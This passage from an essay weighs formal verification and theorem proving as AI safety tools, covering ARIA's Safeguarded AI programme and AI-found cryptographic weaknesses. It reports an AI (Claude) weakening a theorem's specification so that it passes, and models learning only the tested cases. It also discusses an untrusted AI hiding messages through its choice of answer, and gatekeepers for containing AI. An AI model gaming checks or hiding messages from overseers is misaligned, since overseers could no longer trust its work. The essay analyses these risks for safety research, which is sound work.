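Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to the objection about size. The verifier can check each of the network's outputs, so they don't require a proof about the network itself. The water heater could take its settings from any AI, however opaque, if a checker approved each setting first.

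Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers the objection about models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She points out that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. The proof about the heater needs only a limit on the rate of warming, not the exact rate. For viruses, she suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

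Her test is much easier than simulating a body, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had also mentioned DNA inserted directly into a cell with a gene-editing tool. The test would also need reliable predictions of how proteins interact. Ammann accepts that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities, and a commenter on her reply called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

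Small errors in a model also add up over time, as they do across the definitions behind a theorem. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula guarantees only a 37% chance that a plan proved safe in the model stays safe for 1,000 steps. Ammann proposes adding a simple backup controller to address this. The advanced AI stays in control only while the backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead.

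Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety in open conversation. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also hopes to contain AI systems that are good enough at exploiting human psychology to be dangerous to talk to. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids such exploitation. Containing an AI by limiting it to tasks with checkable answers can avoid this problem, but it excludes much of what people use AI for.

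### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's decisions in areas such as energy and clinical trials. A successful demonstration was supposed to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. ARIA reserved £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning.

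ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund would arrive soon "by default". ARIA later dropped the next round of physical demonstrations too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

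Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models. It also acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More teams can apply to build software with machine-checked security properties, and a separate team then attacks that software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each team of builders. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now tests whether AI can make verified security software practical. This goal is more achievable than the original one, but we would learn much less from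 it about controlling a powerful AI.

### Compared with what would have happened anyway

Under the idea of differential progress, a line of work helps safety if it advances protection more than danger, compared with what would have happened without it. A grant that makes a verified firewall available two years early and does not help attackers is a clear gain. But if the grant pays for a prover that a large company would have released a month later, it changes very little, even if the prover is impressive.

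By Dalrymple's account, ARIA's £18 million, for example, would mostly have bought something that AI companies were about to produce anyway. *High impact careers in formal verification* similarly asks people choosing a career to consider whether a problem needs "altruistic pressure" or whether ordinary incentives will solve it.

One argument for theorem proving is that it lets people check an AI's output without trusting the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro emphasize that a proof is valid or invalid whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. This works well when a short specification covers everything that matters, but badly when the AI can alter the specification, as Claude did when it weakened a theorem about the CertiCoq compiler.

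An untrustworthy AI could also send a hidden message through its choice of which correct answer to give. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so this protection would often require a much narrower task.

### Secure software and broken ciphers

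The case for secure infrastructure has better evidence. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Ammann argues that an AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof that rules out a whole class of bugs helps defenders. Better security would also make it harder for people to steal AI models and for an AI to break into other systems.

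But the mathematical ability that produces proofs can also produce attacks. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. They reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods.

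A milder warning had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

These findings expose a limit of verified software. A proof that a program implements an encryption method correctly doesn't show that the method is hard to break. Proofs of security usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard. If an AI finds a fast way to solve that problem, software that matches its specification perfectly can still leak secrets. The failure is like that of the faulty water heater, except that the wrong assumption is about mathematics instead of physics.

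The joint statement doesn't mention Lean or formal proof, so it is evidence about the dangers of mathematical ability in general. In cryptography, formal proof may help defenders more than attackers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running it. A claim that an attack is faster than expected but still impractical, as with AES, is harder to check. A Lean proof can help if experts confirm that the theorem matches the claim. Defenders need to assess such claims early because replacing a cipher takes years.

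Whether the discoveries made people safer depends on who would have made them next. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the weaknesses had always existed, that other laboratories are also advancing, and that early warning gives defenders time. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. These are good reasons to look for weaknesses before releasing a model, but weaker reasons to make models better at finding them, because adversaries also learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

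### Narrow provers and general models

Dalrymple and colleagues also considered theorem proving a relatively safe way to use advanced AI. They imagined an agent that learns only mathematics and computer science and can only add facts to a formal library. Such an agent would know little about the world and have no way to act on it.

The argument that theorem provers are safer because they are narrow was more persuasive when specialized systems led the field. AlphaProof is roughly such a system, but the strongest provers of 2026 are general models that also write software and use the internet, so funding theorem proving in general no longer means funding narrow AI. Developers could still choose a narrow prover for sensitive work, though it would be somewhat less capable.

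If training on formal proofs also makes models better at other tasks, such as hacking or AI research, work on provers could speed up dangerous capabilities. A good test would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, one on formal proofs and one on other material, and compare them on unrelated tasks. The public evidence is much less direct. General models became excellent at Lean, but this shows that general ability carries over to formal proof, not the reverse. The models that found weaknesses in cryptography had learned from far more than proofs. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and a funder shouldn't assume it is zero.

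The same uncertainty affects tools meant for safety. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says that frontier companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their models on. He thinks ARIA's tools and examples, such as verifying a firewall, could be "invaluable" to them. ARIA will release the tools freely, and Dalrymple calls this a win-win because better models will make the tools more useful.

He also sees a benefit for oversight. A model that has to pass a set of tests can learn to handle only the tested cases. A trusted kernel accepts only a proof that covers every case, which is much harder to fake. But a model can still exploit a specification that omits important requirements, and a more reliable training signal may also produce a more capable model. ARIA's tools should favour defence if the skill stays mostly within formal verification, but if it transfers widely to other tasks, the companies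 might gain general capability from a programme intended to control it.

Formal proof can help oversight in a second way. Ammann expects that as AI agents take over the proving, people will be able to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding software that shows reviewers hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. This seems a safer investment than a stronger prover, because it improves the work that machine checking leaves to people.

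### Who pays, and what a safety funder could add

Much of the money for AI theorem proving comes from organizations with their own reasons to keep funding it. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would happen without funders whose main concern is safety.

| Who pays or does the work | For what | Without safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | General models that also prove theorems | Would almost certainly continue |
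| Harmonic, Axiom, Math, Inc. | Provers and large formalizations | Would probably continue while investors support it |
| Lean FRO, Mathlib Initiative | Lean itself and its main library | Depends on donors and users |
| AI for Math Fund | Grants for work on AI and mathematics | Depends on its donors |
| DARPA's expMath programme | AI tools for mathematicians | Would probably continue |
| ARIA | Modelling tools and verified security software | Funded until late 2027 |

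The expMath programme, for example, paid for Lea, the tool by Patel and colleagues that keeps mathematicians in control of AI agents.

A safety-minded funder would therefore add little by paying for another general prover, or for a benchmark that mainly gives companies more training material. Four other kinds of work look more useful:

- **Verified public infrastructure.** Companies don't bear all the harm from their bugs, so they spend too little on preventing them. Implementations of the post-quantum standards are an obvious target now that organizations have to adopt them quickly.
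- **Specifications and world models.** Cheap proofs are worth little without them, and a good model of a power grid could serve many different AI systems.
- **Attacks on verified systems.** Independent testers can find the assumptions that a proof left out.
- **Measurements of transfer.** An experiment with two copies of a model would tell funders whether better provers also speed up other capabilities.

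Informed people disagree most about the second item. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon help model biology or human behaviour. He thinks such help may come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest models and find counterexamples well before then, with experts reviewing the results. AI agents have since written thousands of definitions for mathematics, which supports her view of what they can draft. But the agents were formalizing objects that mathematicians had already specified in prose, and nobody has a complete description of a human cell for them to translate.

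Ammann's plan also depends on AI systems remaining reasonably cooperative. One of her open questions is whether developers will still be able to steer frontier models through 2030. If they can't, the kernel will still reject invalid proofs, but people will have less reason to trust AI help with the models and specifications.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI safe. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-specified programs at many tasks, so people will keep using it. He also points out that anyone can turn a question-answering tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is not a complete solution and wants it to be part of a wider set of safety projects. Both would therefore welcome a verified firewall, but they disagree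 about how much safety research should go towards guarantees for AI that acts in the physical world.
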